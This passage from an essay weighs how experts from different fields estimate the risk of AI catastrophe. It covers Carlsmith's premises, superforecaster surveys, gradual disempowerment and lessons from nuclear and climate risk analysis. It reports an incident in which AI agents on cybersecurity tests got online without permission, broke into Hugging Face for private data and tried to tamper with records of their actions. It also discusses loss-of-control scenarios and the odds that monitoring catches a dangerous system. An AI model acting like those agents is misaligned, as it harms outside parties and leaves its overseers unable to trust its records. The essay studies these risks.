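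Most of those surveyed expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and they found that a model OpenAI released in April 2025 had already reached it.

The specialists were well qualified to say how a capable AI system would change the risk in their own subject. They were less qualified to say when such a system would exist, and testing it required people who knew how to evaluate AI. Suppose a reader accepted the specialists' estimates of a 1.5% risk if the capability existed and 0.3% if it didn't, and gave it a 10% chance of existing in a particular year. The overall risk would be 10% × 1.5% plus 90% × 0.3%, or 0.42%. If the reader then learned that the capability existed, the estimate would rise to 1.5%, more than three times as high, although nobody had learned anything new about biology.

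Even then, 1.5% may not have been the right figure. People who expected the capability in the 2030s may have pictured it alongside that decade's other technology, so they might have given a lower number for a model from 2025. A high test score may also overstate how much a model would help someone in practice. To settle this, AI evaluators and biologists would have to agree on what the score meant, and combining one group's forecast with the other's test result doesn't show that they agree.

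The forecast also depended on policy. The median specialist thought that combining safeguards on AI models with others outside AI would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Whether companies and governments would adopt them is again a question for another field. An epidemic on this scale would fall far short of an AI catastrophe. But forecasts of worse outcomes are also conditional on AI capabilities, and most have no agreed test for when that condition is met.

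### Institutions that depend on one another

Sometimes the answer to each part depends on the answers to all the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, in which humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to come up with ideas and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, neglecting people harms each institution less.

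The institutions also restrain one another. If companies stop paying wages, a government can tax them and share out the money. If the government neglects its citizens, they can organise against it, provided they still have money, information and a culture in which people expect better. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections could weaken together. Companies run by AI could spend more on lobbying, a state funded by their taxes would have less reason to listen to voters, and media produced by AI could make both changes seem normal.

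Some invented numbers show why separate experts might miss this. Suppose each institution's attention to human interests is scored out of 100. Its own need for people contributes 20 points, and the rest is 40% of each of the other two institutions' scores. All three can then stay at 100, since 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. Now suppose AI halves each institution's own need for people, from 20 points to 10. An economist who assumes that culture and the state stay at 100 predicts that the economy will fall to 90. A political scientist and a scholar of culture who do the same calculation for their own institutions also predict 90.

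But each expert has assumed that the other two institutions won't change. If all three fall to 90, each gets only 72 points from the others and falls to 82, then to about 76, until they settle at 50, a fall five times as large as any expert predicted. If the institutions depended on one another less, with half of each score coming from the other two, the same 10-point shock would lower them only to 80. The strength of these links therefore matters as much as the initial shock, and no discipline measures all of them.

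Critics reply that people wouldn't be so passive. If AI systems reliably served their users, people could ask them how to protect human interests and would hear about the danger long before it became irreversible. Critics add that people can keep power without doing useful work. Pensioners vote, and shareholders control companies where they have never worked. On this view, a gradual loss of control requires either AI that doesn't do what its users want or a failure to cooperate, and researchers already study both.

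The point about loyal AI advisers makes the outcome look less likely than the mechanism alone would suggest, but it doesn't remove the problem, because good advice to each person may not help them act together. An owner might understand that handing companies over to AI weakens everyone's position and still do it because a rival would if they didn't. Votes and shares are also only as secure as the courts and governments that enforce them, which are among the institutions in question. Alignment researchers can say whether an adviser would be loyal, but they have no special knowledge of whether millions of well-advised people would cooperate.

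In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. One category is harm from technology that many people create and use, where no one person or organisation is mainly responsible. As an example, they imagine companies that automate their management and trade mostly with one another, and eventually start using up resources that people need to live. Even if competent engineers and lawyers checked each company's conduct, it might be nobody's job to check the companies' combined effect.

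### What each field holds fixed

Experts simplify a problem by holding some things fixed, and another field may expect those same things to change. Economists often treat AI as a tool that does what its owner wants. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, a company divides its human researchers and chips among tasks to produce the most research, and the AI systems only supply labour. This is a reasonable way to study how fast research could go.

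Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

An economic model that counted these agents as 1,200 extra workers would omit how much of their work needs checking, which affects even the speed of research. If a company had to check most of the work by hand, human checkers would become the bottleneck. Without those checks, research might go faster, but misaligned systems could corrupt the training of their successors. An economist's forecast of rapid progress and a safety researcher's forecast of careful oversight may each be reasonable separately but not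 hold for the same company.

The opposite mistake is to understand the technology and assume that institutions will respond to it. Suppose engineers think their monitoring would detect a dangerous AI system 90% of the time, and assume that someone would then shut it down. Political scientists also put the chance that governments would shut down a dangerous system at 90%, because they imagine clear proof of the danger. Multiplying the two gives an 81% chance of stopping the system. But if the monitoring produces only ambiguous warnings, and governments would act on 30% of those, the correct figure is 27%. Neither group has made a mistake about its own subject, and they could have discovered the problem by asking each other what a warning would look like.

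Chan and colleagues warn that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, and they want governments to prepare measures beforehand, such as ways to pause particular research in data centres. Anyone estimating the risk has to judge separately how likely governments are to follow these recommendations.

Assumptions about computing power also conflict. Whitfill and Wu hold it fixed to study what software could do in a short time. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a slower process in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. They note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could grow if AI became more capable and put more people out of work. A forecaster who projects chip supply from past growth is therefore also making an assumption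 about politics, perhaps without noticing.

### Narrowing the gaps

A defender of the reply can answer that a gap is often a question that nobody has split finely enough. For example, the question of whether researchers can replace computing power includes whether small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, which machine learning researchers can test, and how companies divide their spending, which economists can analyse if they get the figures. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment isolated and measured another part, the value of good judgment. In 2024 the question seemed to belong to no field, but several research groups are now working on it.

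These groups often combine several disciplines. Chan and colleagues include specialists in machine learning, economics, law and philosophy, as well as employees of AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mainly economists, published a list of the data they want from those companies. Some of it would be cheap to collect. For example, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling only the researchers would help nearly as much as doubling both, computing power probably isn't limiting their progress.

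This is a good answer, and it should make people slower to declare that a question has no experts, but it has limits. Each split creates more connections to check. Six parts have 15 pairs and twelve have 66. Most of those pairs won't matter, but somebody has to work out which ones do. An active research topic may also have no settled answer. A layperson can now defer to a range of expert opinion on how far researchers can replace computing power, but that range still includes both an intelligence explosion and no explosion.

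Companies also hold much of the evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how AI companies divide their computing power among activities, and suggests software that could label each job automatically. The paper rates this information as highly sensitive, since it would show competitors a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Different companies might also sort the same work into different categories. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research budgets spent on running AI systems to do research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so even good figures could soon be out of date.

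Dividing the question among disciplines helps least where institutions depend on one another, because the answer then depends on the links between them. Researchers can study some of these links. For example, political scientists have long asked whether governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are less attentive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues draw on that work. But oil states employ many people and trade with countries that still need workers and taxpayers. Their history is therefore useful evidence about one government that needs its people less, but much weaker evidence about a world in which no government or company needs people at all.

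## What happened when forecasters were asked for the parts

Splitting the AI risk question into parts could be useful even if no field can settle them. Two people with very different estimates of the overall risk might agree on most of the parts and could then focus on the ones they dispute. Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the parts, and have sometimes asked the same people to estimate the overall risk.

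### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, about Carlsmith's six premises. For each premise after the first, they assumed that all the earlier ones were true. They answered separately in September 2022, then questioned one another's answers online, joined by some other superforecasters. The group gave its final answers in May 2023.

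| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Product of their medians so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some do enormous damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That would be a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

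The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the product of their three probabilities is 42%, twice his. They gave premises 4 and 5 much lower probabilities than he did, which brought their product down to a tenth of his. These were the two largest disagreements, and no established field covers either premise, so neither side could have deferred to a field.

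Agreeing on the first three premises would have moved the totals further apart. Carlsmith's total is about 25 times the superforecasters' product. If both had given the same answers to the first three premises, whatever those answers were, his total would have been 49 times theirs. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than he did, which partly offset the lower combined probability they gave the later ones.

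Good Judgment also asked for the overall probability that all six premises are true. The median was 1%, about five times the product of the medians for the six premises. Some difference is normal, because different people give the middle answer on different premises. But some individuals' answers were also inconsistent. In the first round, one forecaster gave six answers that multiply to 0.4% and an overall figure of 15%. Another gave six that multiply to 0.007% and an overall figure of 5%. Anyone deferring to these two would have to decide whether to use the product of their six answers or their overall figure.

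The superforecasters also answered a simpler split, into two questions. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. If it did exist by then, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, higher than either earlier total, though the later deadline must account for some of the difference.

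These forecasts are more than three years old, and the ones about timing are the most out of date. The group gave AGI only a 12% chance by 2043, while the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected it by 2047 if it arrives this century. The two surveys defined AGI differently, but opinion has clearly moved toward earlier dates. Yet raising premise 1 to 100% would increase the superforecasters' product only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Faster progress would matter much more if it also changed their answers on later premises, for example by leaving governments less time to respond to accidents.

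Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat in response but didn't adopt the superforecasters' estimate. Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. He saw even less reason to defer to them on premise 6, which he considered largely a matter of philosophy. But he allowed that successful forecasters might have their greatest advantage in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which can be hard to argue about. Under Lewis's version of modesty, a person should take those weights from experts.

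### Two per cent by opposite routes

Open Philanthropy had also invited people from several disciplines to review Carlsmith's report. Twelve of them, including philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and a computer scientist, published reviews with probabilities. Their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Four of the reviewers gave these answers:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
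|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the engineer, who worked on an AI research team, both arrived at a total of 2%. But Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 and would almost certainly do enormous damage if the earlier premises held, while the engineer thought nearly the reverse. Replacing Wallace's answer on premise 1 with the engineer's raises Wallace's total to 15%, and replacing only the answer on premise 4 lowers it to 0.2%. Asking only for totals would have hidden this disagreement, which anyone deferring by parts would have to resolve.

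A reviewer's discipline was a poor guide to their answer. The four philosophers among the reviewers gave totals of 0.00002%, 2%, 3.5% and 12%. Thorstad's was by far the lowest because Thorstad gave only 0.1% to premise 3, which depends partly on whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. Thorstad (2026) still rejects the argument that they would, concluding in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of its leading defences supports a claim strong enough to ground the case for catastrophe.

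Some reviewers objected to the list itself. Soares replaced the six premises with three, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and multiplied these to get 77%, which he treated as a minimum. Eli Lifland, whose total was 30%, objected in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* to the report's framing of the question as how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland thought this framing might have biased everyone's estimates downwards, including the other reviewers'. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% Kokotajlo gave overall.

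### Eight weeks of argument

A gap between specialists and superforecasters had already appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists medians of 3% and 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI. The two groups' views hardly converged, but one participant recalled barely any arguing in their part of the tournament.

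In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the two sides more time to debate, using an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this as a way for researchers with conflicting models to design tests of their competing predictions together. One group had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other had 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. The specialists were recruited through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, so they weren't a fair sample of specialists in general.

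Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments.

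The groups agreed about one important part of the question. Both thought that AI would probably outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about four other parts:

- how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
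- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Machine learning researchers are best placed to judge the first two, but how hard it would be to kill everyone and how society would respond are questions largely outside their field. Economists showed a similar pattern in the growth survey by Karger and colleagues, disagreeing more about the effects of highly capable AI than about when it would arrive.

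The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or extremely low well-being, the median probabilities were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The longer deadline and broader definition brought their answers much closer together than eight weeks of argument had.

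Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds about the long-term risk. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were mostly about whether people would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be seen seeking power in harmful ways. Even a definitive answer from alignment researchers might therefore do little to change the sceptics' views.

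One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself independently and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would shift their views. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the sort of event they had in mind, although it may not meet the exact terms of the question.

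Part of the disagreement was again the problem of choosing a reference class, that is, which past cases to learn from. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans on most continents, which often led to the extinction of large mammals.

### Which answers would change a mind

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked more systematically for questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters which events would change their probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For some of these questions, they then measured the value of information, which is the average change in a person's estimate from learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer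 is.

The measure is a percentage of the maximum, which a question would reach only if its answer made the person certain whether extinction would happen. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and a question is equally likely to be answered yes or no. A yes would raise their estimate to 18% and a no would lower it to 2%. The question scores only about 12%, even though it sounds very informative.

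Eight superforecasters rated the questions. Those due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Careful interviews can therefore produce much better questions than picking popular ones. But the best question overall scored only 6.3%. The question was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the global response would then fail to reduce the risk of similar events.

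Specialists who were concerned about AI rated some of the same questions. One asked whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070, as judged by capability tests, alignment tests and the confidence of safety researchers. This question scored 14.7% among the specialists and 0.4% among the superforecasters. On average, a yes would multiply the specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AGI would most likely have no AGI at all. If so, a yes could widen the gap between the two groups' estimates because they would interpret it differently.

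Only six specialists and eight superforecasters answered that question, so one person's opinion could dominate an average. For example, a question about AI systems cutting many people off from their money, voting or the internet had a score of 25% for one superforecaster and much lower scores for most of the others. None of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant, so the ranking may not hold up in a larger sample.

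Seven of the superforecasters later tried a fuller split. They took four of the highest-rated yes-or-no questions and estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and of extinction under each combination. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey about seven months earlier. Five of them didn't change their estimates, but one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether those two were reacting to the intervening news or to thinking through so many scenarios. The fault-tree experiments make the second explanation plausible, since people tend to underestimate whatever a list leaves out.

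### Twenty-four risks rated separately

The 2026 Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, split the subject by type of harm. Its experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. If governments and companies take no additional precautions, they gave these average chances of a catastrophic outcome by 2030:

| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome |
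|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Adding these probabilities together gives the average number of categories in which a catastrophe would occur, rather than the probability of one. Since 18 of the 24 risks had a chance of at least 10%, that average is at least 1.8. An average of 1.8 could mean that separate disasters were almost certain, or that there was a fairly small chance of a single disaster that would count in many categories at once.

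The categories overlap. The study gives the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes self-proliferation in its definitions of both dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals. Competition is a different kind of item because, under its definition, racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so adding it to the rest would count a cause and its effect as two disasters.

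The researchers didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The separate figures show only that this probability is between 21.5%, the highest single figure, and 100%. It would be at least 93% if all the risks were independent, but nothing in the experts' answers supports independence, and the overlaps between the risks are evidence against it.

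The study also gives little sign that splitting the subject produced agreement. Experts saw one another's ratings and reasons over three rounds but remained sharply divided over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The study identifies misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power as areas where estimates are especially hard to check because there are few past cases. The results may also depend on which experts answer. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity among the experts who rated it but eighth when the whole panel chose its top three concerns, though the two questions weren't quite the same.

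### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

Splitting a question could be worthwhile even if it doesn't narrow disagreement, provided it makes people's estimates more accurate. Psychologists have tested this with quantities whose true values they could look up. For instance, someone estimating how many cups of coffee a city drinks in a year could guess the total directly, or guess the population and the yearly number of cups per person and multiply the two.

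Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that splitting a question into parts improved estimates of extreme quantities that people were very unsure about, but often made estimates of other quantities worse. In 1993, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found that splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration (how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right) compared with direct estimates.

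MacGregor and Armstrong's result may not favour splitting the probability of AI catastrophe, even though people are unsure what that probability is. Multiplying guesses helps most when people know more about the factors than about the whole, as they may with a city's population. One factor in the AI estimate is whether AI that had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage would go on to disempower humanity, and few people know more about that than about the overall risk.

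Some AI forecasting systems now split questions as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one, built by Cassi, that generates sub-questions, looks up recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Cassi's system has probably matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But other systems probably have too, and we can't tell from Cassi's score how much the sub-questions helped compared with the other steps.

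The best available check on the long-range AI forecasts is how well the same people predicted nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, although they differed by subject. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, while specialists gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

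Superforecasters did better than specialists on some green technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. This gives some support to deferring to different people on different parts, but the evidence covers only a handful of questions. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

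The results don't help in choosing between the two groups on the larger question, because people who had been more accurate about the near term were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who had been less accurate. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030 and will show more about who can predict AI progress over eight years. That would help in assessing Carlsmith's first premise. It would help much less in judging whether humanity could recover after AI systems had done enormous damage, which is where the superforecasters disagreed with him most.

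## Who puts the parts together, in other subjects and for AI

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about questions that no established field covers. Other subjects have had similar gaps. Engineers estimating the probability of a nuclear meltdown had to combine work from several disciplines, as did economists estimating the cost of global warming. Both groups made some of their worst mistakes when connecting one discipline's work to another's.

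### Meltdowns and common causes

In 1953, the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, proposed a way to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. A disaster would follow from a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so analysts could study each one separately and combine the results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its statisticians didn't understand reactors and its engineers didn't understand statistics. In the mid-1960s a contractor tried again for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power. The contractor's lowest estimate of the probability implied that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

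The Commission's staff were nervous about trying again. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Commission went ahead in 1972 with a team of about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then taken over as regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975.

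Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and splits each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree, like the one for the car that wouldn't start, traces one failure back to its possible causes, in this case the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could disable a safety system. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, so they could estimate the chance of a system failing even if it never had. The team combined the probabilities along each branch, added up the branches that ended in a melted core, and got a chance of one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five either way.

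The calculation depends on whether the failures share a cause. Suppose a reactor needs one working pump to stay cool, and each pump fails to start one time in 100. Engineers install spares, but one cause can stop every pump at once, such as a flood or a maintenance crew making the same mistake on each pump.

| Pumps installed | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | If 1% of a pump's failures have a cause that stops every pump | If 10% do |
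|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the pumps fail independently, the third pump cuts the risk by 99%. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the third pump cuts the risk by about 7%, and someone who multiplied the failure probabilities as if they were independent would think the reactor a thousand times safer than it was.

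A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had this effect. Builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of backup systems apart, so a single fire disabled several of those systems. After five and a half hours, the staff had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves and their only source of extra cooling water was a pump meant for another job, but they repaired the valves in time.

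Rasmussen's team then analysed the fire and calculated a 63% chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner than they did, when the reactor was hotter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out that the formula behind the 63% did not account for why the valves had failed. All four ran on one supply of compressed air, and the staff had used it up. They noted that the same formula would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

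Lewis and colleagues praised the overall method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it handled common causes poorly. They couldn't say whether its estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. Neglecting common causes would make the estimate too low, while ignoring operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, would make it too high.

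Lewis and colleagues also criticized how the study had used specialists. Biologists had two models of how radiation causes cancer and couldn't yet choose between them. Rasmussen's team used the one that predicted fewer deaths. If every cancer followed the other model, the estimate would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 4. The reviewers accepted that the study's biologists had worked honestly, but thought the group didn't cover the full range of scholarly opinion and so had understated the uncertainty. Because they weren't biologists themselves, the reviewers declined to pick a model. They judged that an upper limit about five times the study's figures would cover most of the disagreement. Anyone who defers to a divided field on a question about AI could likewise include the field's full range of opinion in the calculation.

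### What happened to the method

The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks as an important danger, and the reviewers had complained that regulators weren't acting on this. According to Bartel, the Commission then paid for new research on fires, earthquakes and human error, the subjects where the reviewers had found the study weakest.

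Analysts now estimate common-cause failures from records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the American method, which counts how many failures in a group of similar components disable one, two or more of them. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, 1.07% of failures disable both, which is close to the 1% column above. The share rises to 3.47% for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme heat. Analysts also treat pumps, valves and strainers separately, because how often similar components fail together differs greatly by type.

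Recorded common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline, though good for safety, leaves too little data for the next estimates.

We still don't know how accurate the 1975 figure was. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Roughly 100 American reactors have run for most of the half-century since. At the estimated rate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, there was about a 20% chance that at least one core would melt, and one did. That outcome fits the estimate, but it would also fit a rate several times higher.

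The history suggests that people can close a gap between fields. In 1953 estimating the risk of a meltdown was nobody's job, and it is now a profession with its own data and conferences. But that profession developed by studying components that fail often enough to count, and nobody has comparable records for most parts of an AI catastrophe. A common cause of failure could also matter more for AI if copies of one model check each other's work.

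### What a degree of warming costs

Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. To put a price on that tonne, someone also needs a damage function, which gives the share of economic output the world loses at each level of warming. If the loss is 0.25% of output multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, 3°C costs 2.25% of output and 6°C costs 9%. With the same physics but a damage function that puts the loss at 10% for 3°C and still rises with the square, 6°C costs 40%.

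Neither discipline could supply this function alone. Natural scientists knew more about what warming does to forests, ice and rainfall, and economists knew more about how farmers and builders adapt. The economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts from the natural and social sciences about the likely losses. In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he reports that their answers varied enormously, both overall and between natural scientists and mainstream economists. Later accounts usually put the natural scientists' estimates at 20 to 30 times the economists'. The exact ratio means little with so few people, but a layperson's view of climate policy would have depended heavily on which group they deferred to.

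Economists built most of the models, so their assumptions usually prevailed. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that damage estimates typically assume no tipping points before 2100. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, changes drastically. Nordhaus had cited a scientific survey of tipping points to justify leaving them out, although the survey warned that several could arrive this century and that smooth projections might create a false sense of security. If the critics are right, the economists had read the science and still missed the part that undermined their calculation. Millgram expects this kind of mistake when specialists borrow from another field.

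The American government used such models to set its social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne. Howard and Sylvan (2016) note that the official figures came from three models developed by four economists. They report that the economist Robert Pindyck objects that these models depend too heavily on their builders' opinions. Pindyck would abandon them and average a wide range of experts' estimates of the total cost. Howard and Sylvan prefer to keep the models and use surveys of experts to set their most uncertain numbers. Anyone consulting experts on AI can likewise ask them to estimate the total risk directly, or to estimate the separate numbers that a model would combine.

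Economists have since become more worried. In a 2015 survey of those who had published on climate change in leading journals, respondents expected, on average, that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 10%. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* calls this far above the results of older surveys. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) asked a larger group similar questions, and the 738 who replied widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. Only 34% of those invited took part, so the most concerned may be over-represented.

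Estimates of climate damage now have a better basis but remain fragile. *Few and Not So Far Between*, which pools published estimates, describes a dearth of global ones and mentions authors who think the damage may be fundamentally unknowable. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency averaged three separately built damage functions, one of them taken from that paper. The following year the journal *Nature* published a much-cited forecast that climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years. It retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had a large effect on the results. Without that country, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%.

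Climate economists are connecting two well-developed sciences, and they have decades of weather and income data from almost every country, but their estimates still differ by large factors. People trying to connect machine learning to political science have much less to work with.

### The two bodies that review the evidence on AI

Two international bodies now bring together experts from different disciplines to review the evidence on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say on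 the content.

The International AI Safety Report summarises the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, without recommending policies. It draws mainly on published research and states where experts disagree. The 2026 edition covers deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. It judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and it reported that experts differ widely on how likely this is. It gives no overall probability of catastrophe.

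The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Their job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and to write an annual summary that informs policy without prescribing it.

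The UN panel's mandate does not require an overall judgment of catastrophic risk, and it makes such a judgment harder by restricting the panel to non-military uses of AI. Carlsmith's fifth premise depends partly on whether AI systems could acquire the means of destruction, so the panel would have to leave out an important part of that question.

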